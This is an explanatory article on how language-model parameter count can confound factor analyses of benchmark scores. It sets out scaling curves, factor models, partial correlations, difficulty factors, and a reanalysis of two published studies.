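# Model size as a confound in measuring the abilities of language models

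## Benchmarks, parameter counts and latent abilities

Developers and outside researchers compare large language models using standard tests called benchmarks, of which there are now hundreds. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so some researchers treat the scores as signs of underlying abilities. They collect the scores of many models on many benchmarks and use a statistical method, usually factor analysis or principal component analysis, to infer a few quantities that could have produced them. These quantities, which are given names such as "reasoning" or "comprehension", are called latent abilities because nobody observes them directly.

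In several of these studies, the strongest latent ability ranks the models in roughly the same order as their parameter counts. It is therefore unclear whether the factor analysis has measured an ability or only model size, which developers already publish for many models.

### What a benchmark score stands for

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines a benchmark as a standardised test for comparing AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. *Measuring what Matters*, by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), describes a benchmark as a task combined with a metric, which together stand for a phenomenon, the thing people care about. In its example, GSM8K, the task is to answer grade-school mathematics word problems, the metric counts answers that exactly match the correct one, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning.

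Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A model that memorised the answers to the GSM8K questions during training will get a high score, but that score is very weak evidence of its reasoning ability. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced benchmarks. Only about 53% of the articles offered some evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

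Psychologists check tests of abilities they cannot observe directly for convergent validity, which means that tests of the same ability correlate strongly, and discriminant validity, which means that tests of different abilities correlate less. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, illustrates both with mathematics. A model that is above average on the benchmark MATH should also be above average on FrontierMath, another mathematics benchmark. But if its MATH score predicts its score on history trivia just as well, there is no reason to credit it with a mathematical ability in particular.

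Current benchmarks do poorly on that second check. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Reasoning benchmarks often correlated with knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as with other reasoning benchmarks. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with the reasoning tests than with the other bias tests. Desai and colleagues add that their analysis does not account for a single dominant dimension of general model ability, which could drive scores on many benchmarks whatever each one is meant to measure.

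### Why larger models tend to score higher

A language model is a network of simple units arranged in layers. A parameter, or weight, is usually the strength of a connection between two units, and training adjusts the parameters whenever the model's prediction is wrong. The parameter count is the number of parameters in the model. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely downloadable models that Kearns analysed, the counts range from under 1 billion to over 140 billion. Because this range is wide, analysts usually use the logarithm of the count, which makes the step from 1 to 10 billion the same size as the step from 10 to 100 billion.

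Scaling laws are observed relationships between a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, and its size, training data and compute. *Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual form as L − L\* = α·C^β, where L is the loss, L\* is a floor that no amount of training removes, and C is training compute, roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (pieces of text). In one of the paper's fits, β is −0.091, so ten times the compute shrinks the gap between the loss and the floor by about 19%. The law assumes a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, so a model with ten times the parameters gets a hundred times the compute, and its gap shrinks by about a third.

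Loss is not a benchmark score, however. A loss can keep creeping downwards, while accuracy has a ceiling at 100% and, on multiple-choice tests, a floor at the rate of lucky guesses. Owen found in 2024, by Kearns's account, that an S-shaped (logistic) curve described the relation between the logarithm of training compute and benchmark accuracy best. Kearns writes the version for parameter count n as

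score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(log n − b)))

where c is the guessing rate, b the log size at which the curve is halfway up, and a its steepness. Take a test with five options per question, so that c = 0.2, and set a to 1. A model at the midpoint scores 60%, and doubling its size lifts it to about 73%. For a model already at 98.6%, doubling adds less than one point. A benchmark on which all the models guess, or on which all are nearly perfect, will show almost no trace of size.

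Scores on single benchmarks don't always follow the curve. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing data on how task performance depends on loss and found a close fit to a linear law, after transformation, in only 39% of cases. Across the 66 tasks in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), some scores level off with scale, a few get worse, and logistic scaling laws miss the true accuracy by 3.56 percentage points on average. That error is small compared with the gap in accuracy between a very small model and a very large one. Size is therefore a good rough predictor of scores across a wide range of models, but an unreliable guide to any one task. The link between size and scores may also be weakening because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), recent gains have come increasingly from later stages of training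 and from extra computation at the time of use.

### The factor model

Picture a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Rescale every column to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that a score of 1 means one standard deviation better than the average model in the table. Now take any one model and write its scores on the p benchmarks as a vector x. The factor model is

x = Lf + e

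The vector f holds the model's scores on k latent abilities, or factors, where k is much smaller than p. L is a p × k matrix of loadings, each of which measures how strongly one factor is related to one benchmark. The error e covers what the factors don't explain, which is anything peculiar to a single benchmark, such as a confusing prompt or an awkward answer format. The loadings are the same for all models, but the factor scores and errors vary.

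Suppose a benchmark has a loading of 0.8 in a one-factor model. A language model one standard deviation above average on the factor should then score 0.8 standard deviations above average on the benchmark, plus or minus error. The factor accounts for 0.8², or 64%, of the benchmark's variance. This share is the benchmark's communality, and the other 36% is unique to the benchmark. The factor model assumes that the errors of different benchmarks are uncorrelated, so any correlation between two benchmarks must come from the factor. A second benchmark with a loading of 0.7 should therefore correlate with the first at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

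Factor analysis estimates the loadings by finding the values whose products come closest to the observed correlations between benchmarks. For several uncorrelated factors, the model is R = LLᵀ + Ψ, where R is the matrix of correlations between benchmarks, L is the matrix of loadings, and Ψ is a diagonal matrix of benchmark-specific variances.

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, fitted such a model to 60 language models and 44 benchmarks and kept eight factors. They compute a language model's factor scores as LᵀR⁻¹x, a set of weighted sums of its benchmark scores. The factors are named afterwards ("Long-document comprehension", "Grad-level reasoning") based on the benchmarks with the highest loadings, so the names don't affect the calculation. When k is greater than 1, an analyst can rotate the factors, which changes both L and f but fits the data equally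 well, so the data alone cannot determine which version shows the "real" abilities. Maimon and colleagues used an exploratory analysis, in which every benchmark may load on every factor. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher has a theory of which benchmark measures what and fixes some loadings at zero in advance.

### What changes when there is no error term

Principal component analysis, or PCA, starts from the same table and looks for the weighted sum of scores with the largest variance. That sum is the first principal component. The second is the weighted sum with the most variance among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Kearns points out that using the top few components as abilities amounts to using the factor model with e = 0, apart from a technical restriction on the loadings. All variance then counts as shared variance. When an odd answer format trips up some of the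 models on one benchmark, factor analysis has somewhere to put the damage, and PCA can only mix it into the components. (Some statisticians do write PCA with an error term, as in *Neural and Genetic Bases for Human Ability Traits*, but its variance is the same for every test, so noisy tests and clean ones get equal treatment.)

The calculations differ mainly in the diagonal of the correlation matrix, where PCA leaves ones and factor analysis substitutes estimated communalities. According to *An Overview of Statistical Data Analysis* (2019), the two methods give similar patterns of loadings but different amounts of explained variance.

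For example, if six benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.5, a single factor has loadings of 0.71 and explains 50% of the variance. The first principal component has loadings of 0.76 and explains (1 + 5 × 0.5)/6, or 58%. The extra eight percentage points are benchmark-specific variance that PCA counts as common. With 44 benchmarks, the component's share would fall to 51%, so the choice between factor analysis and PCA matters most when there are few benchmarks. The latest version of the Open LLM Leaderboard has six.

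### Positive manifolds and general factors

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on all the others. When every pair of tests in a set correlates positively, the pattern is called a positive manifold. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, describe how the psychologist John Carroll found the same pattern in more than 400 datasets from the twentieth century. In each, a general component accounted for around 40% of the differences between people, sometimes more. Language models show the pattern as well. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), all 15 correlations among six benchmarks are positive, though the one between a coding test and a test of difficult general knowledge is only 0.04.

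A general factor is one on which all or nearly all the tests load positively. Ilić and Gignac report one for language models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), with all 12 of their tests loading on it at an average of 0.81.

When all the correlations between tests are positive, a theorem about matrices guarantees that the first principal component gives every test a weight of the same sign, whatever the tests measure. The positive correlations are a real finding that needs explaining, but the general factor does not show what causes them. Deary and colleagues write that the cause of the general factor in people is still unknown, and they mention an early theory by Godfrey Thomson in which such correlations arise without any general ability.

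### How a method that uses only scores can return size

A single ability that every benchmark draws on would produce a positive manifold, but so would some other common cause. Ikram (2019), in *The disjunctive cause criterion by VanderWeele*, defines a confounder, in simple terms, as a common cause of the exposure and the outcome. For example, people who carry cigarette lighters have more strokes because smoking leads to both, although neither affects the other.

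The usual first check is a partial correlation: the correlation left between two variables once the part predictable from a third has gone. For variables x and y and a third variable z it is

(r_xy − r_xz·r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Suppose that among schoolchildren shoe size and vocabulary correlate at 0.64, and that each correlates at 0.8 with age. The numerator of the partial correlation controlling for age is 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0, so the partial correlation is also 0. Among children of the same age, those with bigger feet would not tend to know more words.

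Benchmark scores can behave like shoe size and vocabulary, with parameter count in the role of age. If two benchmarks test unrelated skills that both improve with size, their scores will correlate across models, and a factor analysis will find a common factor (the next section works through this with numbers). The calculation can't show that size is responsible, because parameter counts appear nowhere in x, R or L. But a weighted sum of scores that all rise with log size will also rise with log size. It can even follow size more closely than any single benchmark does, because variation specific to each test partly cancels in the sum. The result is a size factor, a factor whose scores mainly order the models by parameter count.

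A factor that reflects model size can also have a misleading name. Analysts normally name a factor after the benchmarks with the highest loadings, so if the benchmarks most sensitive to size happen to be reading tests, an analyst will call the factor "comprehension". Kearns argues that something similar usually happens with language models, and that estimated abilities "effectively collapse into proxies for the LLM's parameter count". There is a separate dispute about whether size is a confounder to remove or a cause that works through real ability, and a partial correlation cannot settle it.

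### Why people are a different case

Factor analysis was developed on human test scores, where no variable is quite like parameter count. The nearest physical analogue is probably brain volume. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, pooled 86 studies with more than 26,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, which is about 6% of the variance. Brain volume has to be measured with a scan and nobody chooses it, whereas developers choose a model's parameter count and often put it in the name (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 405B). *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) links about 40% of the variance in Open LLM Leaderboard scores to size. In children, age raises nearly every test score at once, and psychologists have corrected for it since the early days of testing.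 The original IQ divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age.

Inference from a factor analysis also assumes that the models sampled represent some larger population, and it is hard to say what that population would be. Hardy and colleagues note that many leaderboard entries are fine-tunes (copies with some extra training), merges or compressed versions of a few base models, so several thousand entries contain far fewer independent cases. Kearns adds that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and that the field changes too fast for one year's models to represent the next year's.

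The choice of models also determines how much size can affect the results. Among the open models in Maimon and colleagues' table, parameter counts run from 2 to 27 billion, a little over one power of ten. In Desai and colleagues' table, they run from 0.5 to 685 billion, more than three powers of ten. Where scores rise with log size, the wider range adds more size-driven variance to the scores on every benchmark, which strengthens the correlations between benchmarks. Two teams could run identical benchmarks and find general factors of quite different strength only because one team included more very small and very large models.

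## How size becomes the first factor: a worked example

Nobody knows exactly what produced the scores on a real leaderboard, so this example uses invented scores, whose causes we choose. That makes it easy to check whether a factor analysis finds those causes. Suppose many language models take four tests, in arithmetic, translation, trivia and coding. Let s be the logarithm of a model's parameter count. Both s and the scores on each test are rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

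### World A: the tests share only size

In World A, a model's score on test i is

x_i = 0.7s + 0.714e_i

The error e_i also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and is unrelated to size and to the errors on the other tests. The weight 0.714 is √0.51, which makes the variance of each score 0.49 + 0.51 = 1.

Any two tests have only s in common, so all six pairs correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

When all the correlations are equal, the first principal component gives every test the same weight, so it is proportional to the sum of the four scores. Its variance is the sum of any row of the correlation matrix, 1 + 3 × 0.49 = 2.47. The total variance of four standardised tests is 4, so the first component accounts for 2.47/4, or 62%, of it. The other three components account for about 13% each.

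We can measure how closely this component follows size by summing the four scores. The sum's covariance with s is 4 × 0.7 = 2.8. Its variance is the total of four variances of 1 and twelve covariances of 0.49, which is 9.88, so its standard deviation is 3.14. Its correlation with size is therefore 2.8/3.14 = 0.89, although each test alone correlates with size at only 0.70. With 44 such tests, the correlation would be 0.99.

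Factor analysis doesn't reveal the cause either. It returns one factor with a loading of 0.7 on every test, and the factor scores rank the models exactly as the component does.

The partial correlation between any two tests, controlling for size, is

(0.49 − 0.7 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.7²) = 0

In World A, a model that is unusually good at arithmetic for its size is no more likely than any other to be good at translation for its size. But an analyst who had only the scores would see positive correlations between every pair of tasks, and one strong component followed by three weak ones. The analyst could easily report a general ability.

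### World B: a second shared influence

Now add something else that helps on all four tests and has nothing to do with size. The quality of the training data would do. Call it u, standardise it, and give it a weight of 0.5:

x_i = 0.7s + 0.5u + 0.51e_i

The error weight is now √0.26 = 0.51, which keeps each test's variance at 1. Any two tests now correlate at 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74. The first component has a variance of 1 + 3 × 0.74 = 3.22 and accounts for about 80% of the total variance.

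The summed score's covariance with size is still 2.8, because each test's correlation with size hasn't changed. But its variance has grown to 4 + 12 × 0.74 = 12.88, so its correlation with size falls to 2.8/√12.88 = 0.78. The partial correlation between two tests, controlling for size, is now (0.74 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49) = 0.49, because among models of equal size, those with better data tend to do better on all the tests.

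World B therefore has a stronger general factor than World A, but size accounts for a smaller share of it. The share of variance that a first component explains, usually the main number reported in these analyses, does not measure how much of the component is due to size.

### Two readings of the same correlations

The formula for World B describes two separate influences, size and data quality, each acting directly on every test. The same formula can also describe a single ability. Define

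a = (0.7s + 0.5u)/0.86 = 0.81s + 0.58u

where 0.86 is √0.74, the number that gives a a standard deviation of 1. The scores are then

x_i = 0.86a + 0.51e_i

On this reading, large models and models with good data have more of an ability a, and only this ability affects the scores. Each test has a loading of 0.86 on a, and the correlation between a and size is 0.81.

Two tests still correlate at 0.86² = 0.74, and each test still correlates with size at 0.86 × 0.81 = 0.70, so the partial correlations are also unchanged. Adding parameter count as a fifth column doesn't distinguish the two readings, because both imply the same five-by-five correlation matrix. Data from more models would only make the estimates of these correlations more precise.

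Statisticians know this problem in a more general form. Confounding is statistically identical to mediation, in which a third variable carries the effect of one variable to another. *Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect* (2000) concludes that the two "can be distinguished only on conceptual grounds".

In World A, the partial correlations would be exactly zero whether size affected the scores directly or completely determined an ability that produced them. They show that the tests share nothing beyond size, but not how size affects the scores.

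Correlations can sometimes rule out the simplest version of the single-ability reading. The two readings of World B match because size and data quality have the same ratio of weights, 7 to 5, on every test. Suppose a fifth test depends on size with a weight of 0.7 and not on data quality at all. It correlates with the other four tests at 0.49, so its loading on the ability a would have to be 0.49/0.86 = 0.57. That predicts a correlation with size of 0.57 × 0.81 = 0.46, but the actual correlation is 0.70. Someone who believes in the ability can still make the correlations fit by saying that the fifth test measures a second ability, which also grows with size.

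The same disagreement exists about human intelligence. The LessWrong post *g a statistical myth* describes a disagreement between the statistician Cosma Shalizi and a blogger called Dalliard. In the post's paraphrase, Shalizi grants that positively correlated tests give fairly consistent measurements of "general intelligence" but denies that this implies a single underlying factor. Dalliard replies that people can fall along one scale of intelligence whatever the brain is like underneath. Both positions fit the correlations, as do the two readings of World B.

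### The range of sizes in the sample

The weight of 0.7 on size depends on the sample of models as well as on the tests. Suppose the models in the original sample are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from 0.32 to 320 billion parameters. If a second team tests only models from 1.8 to 56 billion, the standard deviation of log size is halved.

In World A, halving the spread quarters the variance that size contributes to each test, from 0.49 to 0.1225. The errors still contribute 0.51. The correlation between two tests becomes 0.1225/(0.1225 + 0.51) = 0.19, and the first component's share drops from 62% to (1 + 3 × 0.19)/4, or about 40%. Four uncorrelated tests would give 25%, so most of the general factor has gone.

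| Sample | Correlation between tests | First component's share | Component's correlation with size | Partial correlation given size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A, full range | 0.49 | 62% | 0.89 | 0 |
| World A, half the spread | 0.19 | 40% | 0.70 | 0 |
| World A, all one size | 0 | 25% | none | 0 |
| World B, full range | 0.74 | 80% | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| World B, half the spread | 0.59 | 69% | 0.53 | 0.49 |
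| World B, all one size | 0.49 | 62% | none | 0.49 |

The first and last rows have the same correlation between tests and the same first component. In the first row, the tests correlate only because the models differ in size. In the last row, the models are all the same size, and the correlation comes entirely from differences in data quality. So benchmark correlations published without parameter counts can't show whether the general factor is entirely due to size or not due to size at all.

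The partial correlations are the only column that doesn't change with the sample, so they are more comparable between studies than the strength of a general factor, at least when scores rise linearly with log size.

Researchers on ageing have the same problem with samples of mixed ages. Hofer, Flaherty and Hoffman (2006) note in *Cross-sectional analysis of time-dependent data* that such studies find moderate to high levels of shared age-related variance among quite diverse measures. Eyesight and memory can correlate in these samples just because both change with age, as shoe size and vocabulary do among schoolchildren, so the correlation doesn't show that some people age faster than others in every respect. They demonstrate this algebraically and in a simulation, and recommend studying people within narrow bands of age. The equivalent for language models is a narrow band of sizes, though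 few leaderboards have enough independently trained models in one band to analyse.

### How size can pass for several abilities

Size can produce more than the one factor seen so far, because benchmark scores follow S-shaped curves as size increases, while factor analysis and PCA capture only linear relationships.

Psychologists came across the problem in 1941, when J. P. Guilford analysed ten subtests of pitch discrimination, with differences ranging from an easy 30 cycles per second to a very hard 0.5. He found three factors, though one might expect only one because the subtests were all the same task. He could not explain the three factors and accepted that they were distinct abilities. Bond (1994), in *Too Many Factors in Factor Analysis?*, argues that they were more likely three levels of difficulty of one ability, and takes the explanation from a paper that appeared a few months after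 Guilford's.

That paper, Ferguson's *The Factorial Interpretation of Test Difficulty* (1941), starts from the fact that two questions of unequal difficulty cannot correlate perfectly. Suppose 90% of models answer an easy question correctly, 50% answer a hard one correctly, and every model that gets the hard one right also gets the easy one right. This is the closest agreement possible at those success rates, yet the correlation is only (0.5 − 0.9 × 0.5)/(0.3 × 0.5) = 0.33. Two questions of equal difficulty could reach 1. Questions of similar difficulty therefore correlate more strongly with each other than with the rest, and factor analysis turns each group of them into a factor. Ferguson found that the same thing happens with whole tests. Such a factor is usually called a difficulty factor.

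McDonald (1967), in *Nonlinear Factor Analysis*, explained the cause more precisely. Tests with widely different average scores need not produce an extra factor if each score rises linearly with the ability. The extra factor comes from curves that bend at different levels of ability. Scores on an easy test level off near the maximum just as scores on a hard test begin to rise, so no single linear factor can fit both.

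In this example, a model with n parameters scores n/(n + m) on a test, where m is the size at which a model gets half the answers right. This is the logistic curve from the previous section, with a steepness of 1 and no guessing. Seven models take four tests, which have m equal to 0.32, 3.2, 32 and 320 billion parameters. Luck, data quality and error have no effect, so size alone determines a model's score on each test.

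| Parameters (billions) | Easiest test | Second test | Third test | Hardest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 50% | 9% | 1% | 0% |
| 1 | 76% | 24% | 3% | 0% |
| 3.2 | 91% | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 10 | 97% | 76% | 24% | 3% |
| 32 | 99% | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 100 | 100% | 97% | 76% | 24% |
| 320 | 100% | 99% | 91% | 50% |

Tests adjacent in difficulty correlate at around 0.9, those two steps apart at 0.69, and the easiest and hardest at 0.50. In a PCA, the first component explains 83% of the variance and correlates with log size at more than 0.99. The second explains 15%, with positive loadings for the two easier tests and negative loadings for the two harder ones. The tests contain no error, so that 15% can't be noise, and an analyst might well name the second component "basic versus advanced skills".

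With only four tests, the analyst would probably drop this component. A common rule is to keep a component only if its variance is larger than that of a single test, and this component's variance is 0.60. With eight tests, two at each level of difficulty, its variance doubles to 1.20, so the analyst would keep it under the same rule.

Scores on the second component are lowest for the smallest and largest models and highest for the 10-billion-parameter model in the middle. They form a symmetrical arch, so their correlation with log size is exactly zero. An analyst who correlated each component with log size would conclude that only the first depended on size, when size had produced both.

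Partial correlations also fail here because they remove only the linear effect of log size. After that adjustment, the easiest test still correlates with its neighbour at 0.69 and with the hardest test at −0.81. Remaining correlations like those in World B are weak evidence of a second influence unless the analyst has accounted for the shape of the curves.

Real benchmarks have the conditions that can produce this effect. Kearns fitted a separate curve against log size for each of 19 reasoning tasks and found that both the midpoints and the slopes varied from task to task.

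The psychologist Louis Guttman had a rival explanation for why correlations are high between neighbouring tests and fall with distance. He thought the tests increased in complexity, each requiring all the abilities of the one before plus one more. McDonald objects that shifting one curve along one axis gives nearly the same pattern. In his example, five tests follow the same quadratic curve, each shifted a little further along, and the correlations range from 0.955 between neighbours to −0.600 between the extremes. A linear analysis needs two factors to reproduce these correlations, although the tests depend on only one variable.

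### Telling a difficulty factor from an ability

A difficulty factor can be recognized by its loadings, which follow the tests' average scores. In the example above, the averages are 87%, 64%, 36% and 13%, and the loadings on the second component are 0.50, 0.23, −0.23 and −0.50. Plotted against each other, they fall very nearly on a straight line. McDonald found the same relation in real data from Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of reasoning with patterns. He then showed that the suspect factor corresponded to the curvature in the relation between the subtests and a single ability.

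One remedy is to straighten the curves before the analysis. Replacing each score p with log(p/(1 − p)) gives log n − log m, which is a straight line in log size. All the correlations rise to 1 and the second component vanishes. *The Factorial Analysis of Multiple Item Tests* reports a similar result for human tests, where unequal difficulty introduced a spurious factor and transforming the variances and covariances removed it. The transformation is harder to apply to real scores because it stretches small differences near 0% and 100%, where noise matters most, and on a multiple-choice test the analyst also has to subtract the guessing rate.

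Single questions have no curve to straighten, because a model gets each one either right or wrong. Wherry and Gaylord (1944), in *Factor Pattern of Test Items and Tests as a Function of the Correlation Coefficient*, blamed the difficulty factors on the ordinary correlation coefficient. According to McDonald, they recommended the tetrachoric correlation instead, which estimates how strongly two continuous abilities correlate, assuming each question records only whether an ability has passed some threshold. Bauer (2005) lists two better options: the polychoric correlation, which generalises the tetrachoric, and item response models, which build the S-shaped curve into the analysis.

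Tetrachoric correlations need many test-takers, and few language models are available. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) used 29 models to estimate the 91,378 correlations among 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard expert questions. The resulting matrix implied that some weighted sums of scores had negative variance, which is impossible, so it could not be used for a confirmatory factor analysis.

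A factor whose loadings follow difficulty perfectly may still be an ability. McDonald allows that easy and difficult tasks "may after all be different in kind" and suggests that Guilford's pitch tests could be an example, contrary to Bond's view. The same could be true of language models. A research-level proof is harder than a grade-school word problem, but it may also require something that the word problem doesn't.

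## Two early factor analyses whose main factor tracked size

In two early studies of language models, researchers extracted factors from benchmark scores and compared those factors with parameter count. The main factor correlated with size in both studies, and both teams took this to mean that bigger models have more ability.

### Three factors from 29 models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) uses scores from HELM, a large set of tests that Stanford researchers introduced in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022). HELM gives every model the same tasks with the same prompts, so models from different developers can be compared. Burnell and colleagues used 27 of the tasks, leaving out those with too many missing scores, those with no clear cognitive basis, and a near-duplicate. Their 29 models ranged from 0.41 to 530 billion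 parameters, an almost 1,300-fold difference.

The correlations between tasks were mostly positive and averaged 0.56, which is enough to guarantee a strong first component. By the row-sum formula used for World A, a simple sum of scores on 27 such tasks captures (1 + 26 × 0.56)/27, or 58%, of the total variance, and the first principal component must capture at least as much.

Burnell and colleagues used three factors, a number they chose with the Hull method, which weighs a factor model's fit against its complexity. They rotated the factors in a way that lets them correlate with each other. Together the three explain 82% of the variance.

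| Factor | Share of variance | Tests with high loadings | Correlation with log size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 33% | XSUM (summarising news), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 0.70 (0.46 to 0.85) |
| Language modelling | 31% | The Pile, ICE and TwitterAAE (predicting the next piece of text) | 0.49 (0.16 to 0.72) |
| Reasoning | 17% | GSM8K (mathematics), TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods), BBQ | 0.51 (0.19 to 0.73) |

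Comprehension is the largest factor in this table, but only by a small margin. Rotation spreads the variance of the strong first component over all three factors, so none of them is the "general" factor that a PCA would have returned.

The factors' names came from Burnell, a cognitive scientist, who had labelled each task with the main ability he thought it tested. Most, but not all, of the tasks with high loadings on a factor had similar labels. WikiFact, a test of factual recall, has a loading of 0.82 on comprehension, and BBQ, the test of social bias, has one of the highest loadings on reasoning. Burnell and colleagues suggest that a model has to reason in the moment to avoid BBQ's biased answers, and they concede that naming factors is somewhat subjective. Burnell's co-author José Hernández-Orallo also co-wrote *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*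 (2025), which mentions factor analysis among the methods whose results are hard to interpret.

WikiFact tests factual recall, which may be especially sensitive to model size. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* compares TNLG v2, which has 530 billion parameters, with a 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic. The two had similar accuracy on most tasks, but on WikiFact the larger model scored 34.3% and the smaller one 22.3%. A factor that draws partly on stored facts could therefore track parameter count, and readers would not be able to tell this from the name "comprehension".

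The three-factor model fit poorly. The CFI compares a model with one in which all the tests are unrelated, and is 1 for a perfect fit. The RMSEA measures how far the model's correlations are from the observed ones, with an allowance for complexity, and is 0 for a perfect fit. By the conventions that Kearns cites, an acceptable model has a CFI of at least 0.90 and an RMSEA of at most 0.10. The three-factor model had a CFI of 0.70 and an RMSEA of 0.26. Burnell and colleagues had expected a poor fit because their sample was small. Their model uses 78 free loadings to reproduce 351 correlations, all estimated from 29 language models.

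They therefore repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method, which they consider more robust in small samples, and again found three factors with much the same tests in each. This gives some reassurance about the statistics, but the second analysis used the same scores from the same 29 models, so if size had shaped the first set of factors, it would have shaped the second too.

The reasoning factor depends on even fewer models. Two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, have reasoning scores of 3.11 and 3.58, and no other model scores above 1.04. These two closely related models account for 78% of the variance in the reasoning scores.

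### The three factors with size held constant

Burnell and colleagues did not calculate partial correlations, but their table of correlations has all the numbers we need to do it here. For comprehension and reasoning, which correlate with each other at 0.51 and with log size at 0.70 and 0.51, the formula gives

(0.51 − 0.70 × 0.51) / √((1 − 0.70²)(1 − 0.51²)) = 0.25

| Pair of factors | Correlation in the study | With log size held constant (our calculation) | Approximate 95% interval |
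|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension and reasoning | 0.51 | 0.25 | −0.14 to 0.57 |
| Comprehension and language modelling | 0.43 | 0.14 | −0.25 to 0.49 |
| Language modelling and reasoning | 0.22 | −0.04 | −0.41 to 0.34 |

At least half of each correlation between the factors disappears after accounting for model size. Burnell and colleagues had compared these correlations with those between human abilities, which psychologists often attribute to complex tasks needing several abilities at once. In this sample, model size would be a simpler explanation for most of the overlap, because the models that score high on two factors are often the larger ones.

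With only 29 models, the intervals are wide. All three include zero, so the factors may be unrelated among models of equal size. They also include values close to the original correlations, so size may explain little of those correlations. Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they assume the models are independent, and 17 of the 29 came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere.

The same caution applies to one of the study's main conclusions, that size is more strongly related to comprehension (a correlation of 0.70) than to the other two abilities (0.51 and 0.49). If size were equally related to all three factors, a sample of 29 would still produce a gap this large about one time in six, according to a standard test for comparing correlations within one sample.

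Holding size constant also leaves more than half of the variance in each factor, since log size accounts for 49% of the variance in comprehension, 26% in reasoning and 24% in language modelling. Some of the remaining variance is associated with how developers trained the models. Instruction tuning, which is extra training in following instructions, correlates at 0.44 with reasoning and at −0.50 with language modelling. Burnell and colleagues consider this logical, since such training moves a model away from pure text prediction and towards answering questions. The text a model learned from may matter too. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, scores far above the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the language modelling factor, and *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* notes that some of the models were trained on The Pile, one of the test sources.

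The study provides little evidence about another measure of scale, the number of training tokens. The correlations between token count and the three factors are all close to zero, but token counts were available for only 19 models and ranged only from 180 to 400 billion. When token counts vary this little, training compute depends mostly on parameter count, so this sample can't show whether compute or parameter count matters.

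### Six models with doubtful sizes

Burnell and colleagues may also have understated the link with size, because some of their parameter counts look wrong. OpenAI never officially published the sizes of the GPT-3 models it sold under the names ada, babbage, curie and davinci. Burnell and colleagues list the first three at 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, but *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* lists them at 0.35, 1.3 and 6.7 billion.

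The smaller figures are more likely. EleutherAI, an open research group, ran the four models on standard tests and compared the results with those OpenAI had published for GPT-3 models of known size. Ada scored 43.4% on HellaSwag, close to the 43.6% of OpenAI's 0.35-billion-parameter model and well below the 62.8% of its 2.7-billion-parameter model. EleutherAI calls this evidence suggestive but not ironclad.

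The correction affects six of the 29 models if we assume that the InstructGPT versions of ada, babbage and curie are the same size as the originals. We recalculated the correlations from the study's factor scores. OPT and TNLG each appear twice without a size, so we gave the higher score to the larger version. With Burnell's sizes, comprehension correlates with log size at 0.77. We don't know why this is somewhat higher than the reported 0.70. With the corrected sizes, the correlation is 0.86, which would mean that size accounts for almost three quarters of the variance in comprehension.

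With the corrected sizes, the correlations between the factors are about 0.17, −0.12 and −0.16 when size is held constant, so none is clearly positive. This analysis is slightly circular, because EleutherAI inferred the sizes from test scores, and one of its tests, HellaSwag, is also among the 27 tasks. But the gap between 0.35 billion and 2.7 billion parameters is too large for that circularity to explain.

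Much of the 0.86 correlation with log size comes from the five smallest models. On the corrected figures, these models, all with 1.3 billion parameters or fewer, have the five lowest comprehension scores. Among the other 24 models, the correlation is 0.62.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* reports that size reliably predicts accuracy among models of the same family, but that across all models it is not a good predictor for any single task. This is compatible with the results of the two factor analyses because, as in World A, a factor built from many tests can follow size closely even when each test follows it loosely. The paper also found that all the models that won clearly more than half of their comparisons with other models had at least 50 billion parameters, though some of the best were only just above that size.

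### One general factor from a large leaderboard

The second study, first released as a preprint, was Ilić's *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023). Ilić analysed all 1,232 models then on the Open LLM Leaderboard and found one factor that explained 85% of the variance. The factor's correlation with parameter count was 0.48.

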